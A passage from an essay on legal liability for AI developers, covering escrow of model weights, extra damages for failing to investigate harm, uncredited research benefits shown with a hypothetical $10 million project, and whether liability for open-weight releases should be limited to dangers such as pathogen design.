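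Developers cannot record how people use weights on their own computers. But they could deposit a copy of the weights, the order of the training data and any watermark keys with an independent body, so that experts could test a suspect model later. If nobody could identify the attacker's model even then, a court could divide the loss among careless developers, much as in *Sindell*. Developers could then no longer avoid paying by releasing weights openly, but some would pay for attacks that did not involve their models.

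Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that fails to investigate or disclose harm, or that does not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not hired such investigators. But his proposals apply only once a court has found the developer responsible for an injury, so a developer that managed to hide its connection to the injury would avoid these penalties too. Someone therefore needs to check the records before any harm occurs, and Ramakrishnan similarly calls for regulation in addition to liability.

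### Research that benefits outsiders

*Negative liability* (2009) points out that people generally have to compensate those they harm, but have no general duty to pay for the benefits they get from someone else's work. Holding Cedar liable for harm without crediting it for the benefits of its work would therefore lead to too little research and publication.

The uncredited benefits may be very large. *R and D is a huge externality*, an online essay, cites an estimate by Jones and Summers that each dollar spent on research and development creates $14 of value on average. Suppose Cedar could spend $10 million to develop a method worth $140 million, of which it would keep $12 million. A $3 million charge for expected harm would turn its $2 million profit into a $1 million loss. If Cedar abandoned the project, society would lose a net benefit of $127 million. The average covers all research,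 so the figure for a particular AI method could be very different.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* found that low to moderate liability costs increased product innovation by manufacturers, while very high costs reduced it. At the average cost in its sample, liability raised the intensity of research and development by 15%. But manufacturers can reduce their liability by designing safer products, whereas Cedar cannot redesign what its readers build. Liability for its paper is therefore more likely to discourage publication.

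A court could not solve the problem by deducting the benefits of Cedar's research from the hospitals' damages, since other people received those benefits. The government would have to pay for them. Ramakrishnan considers a subsidy that developers would receive after a lawsuit, and argues that it would amount to a public compensation scheme for injuries caused by AI. Requiring victims to win a lawsuit first would make such a scheme needlessly expensive to run.

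Some people think an activity should stop if its earnings cannot cover the damage it does. An English court took this view of dangerous machines in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). Ramakrishnan replies that liability has probably driven valuable products, such as vaccines, off the market or reduced their production.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that generosity does not excuse carelessness, and compares special treatment for open-source AI to a discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits. This is a good argument for making Alder test its weights before giving them away, but it does not show that Alder should pay after taking every reasonable precaution, which is when uncredited benefits matter most.

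Defenders of stricter liability can reply that a rule limited to the worst dangers, such as designing new pathogens, would leave ordinary research alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that releasing the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. If so, society would lose little from liability that deterred such a release. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends a compatible approach, in which open-source AI's protection from liability depends on the risk. Limiting the rule this way would also partly address the objection in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* to reforms that would discourage open development.

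Ramakrishnan doubts that even the most dangerous abilities can be separated from their benefits for long. He argues that once many models can carry out serious cyberattacks, releasing another might help defenders more than attackers. His argument is strong for hacking, because defenders need to find the same flaws that attackers exploit. It is weaker for designing pathogens, because producing and distributing a vaccine can take much longer than releasing a virus. A legislature that wants to charge for only a few abilities should therefore start with pathogens, and review any charge for hacking as models with that ability become common.
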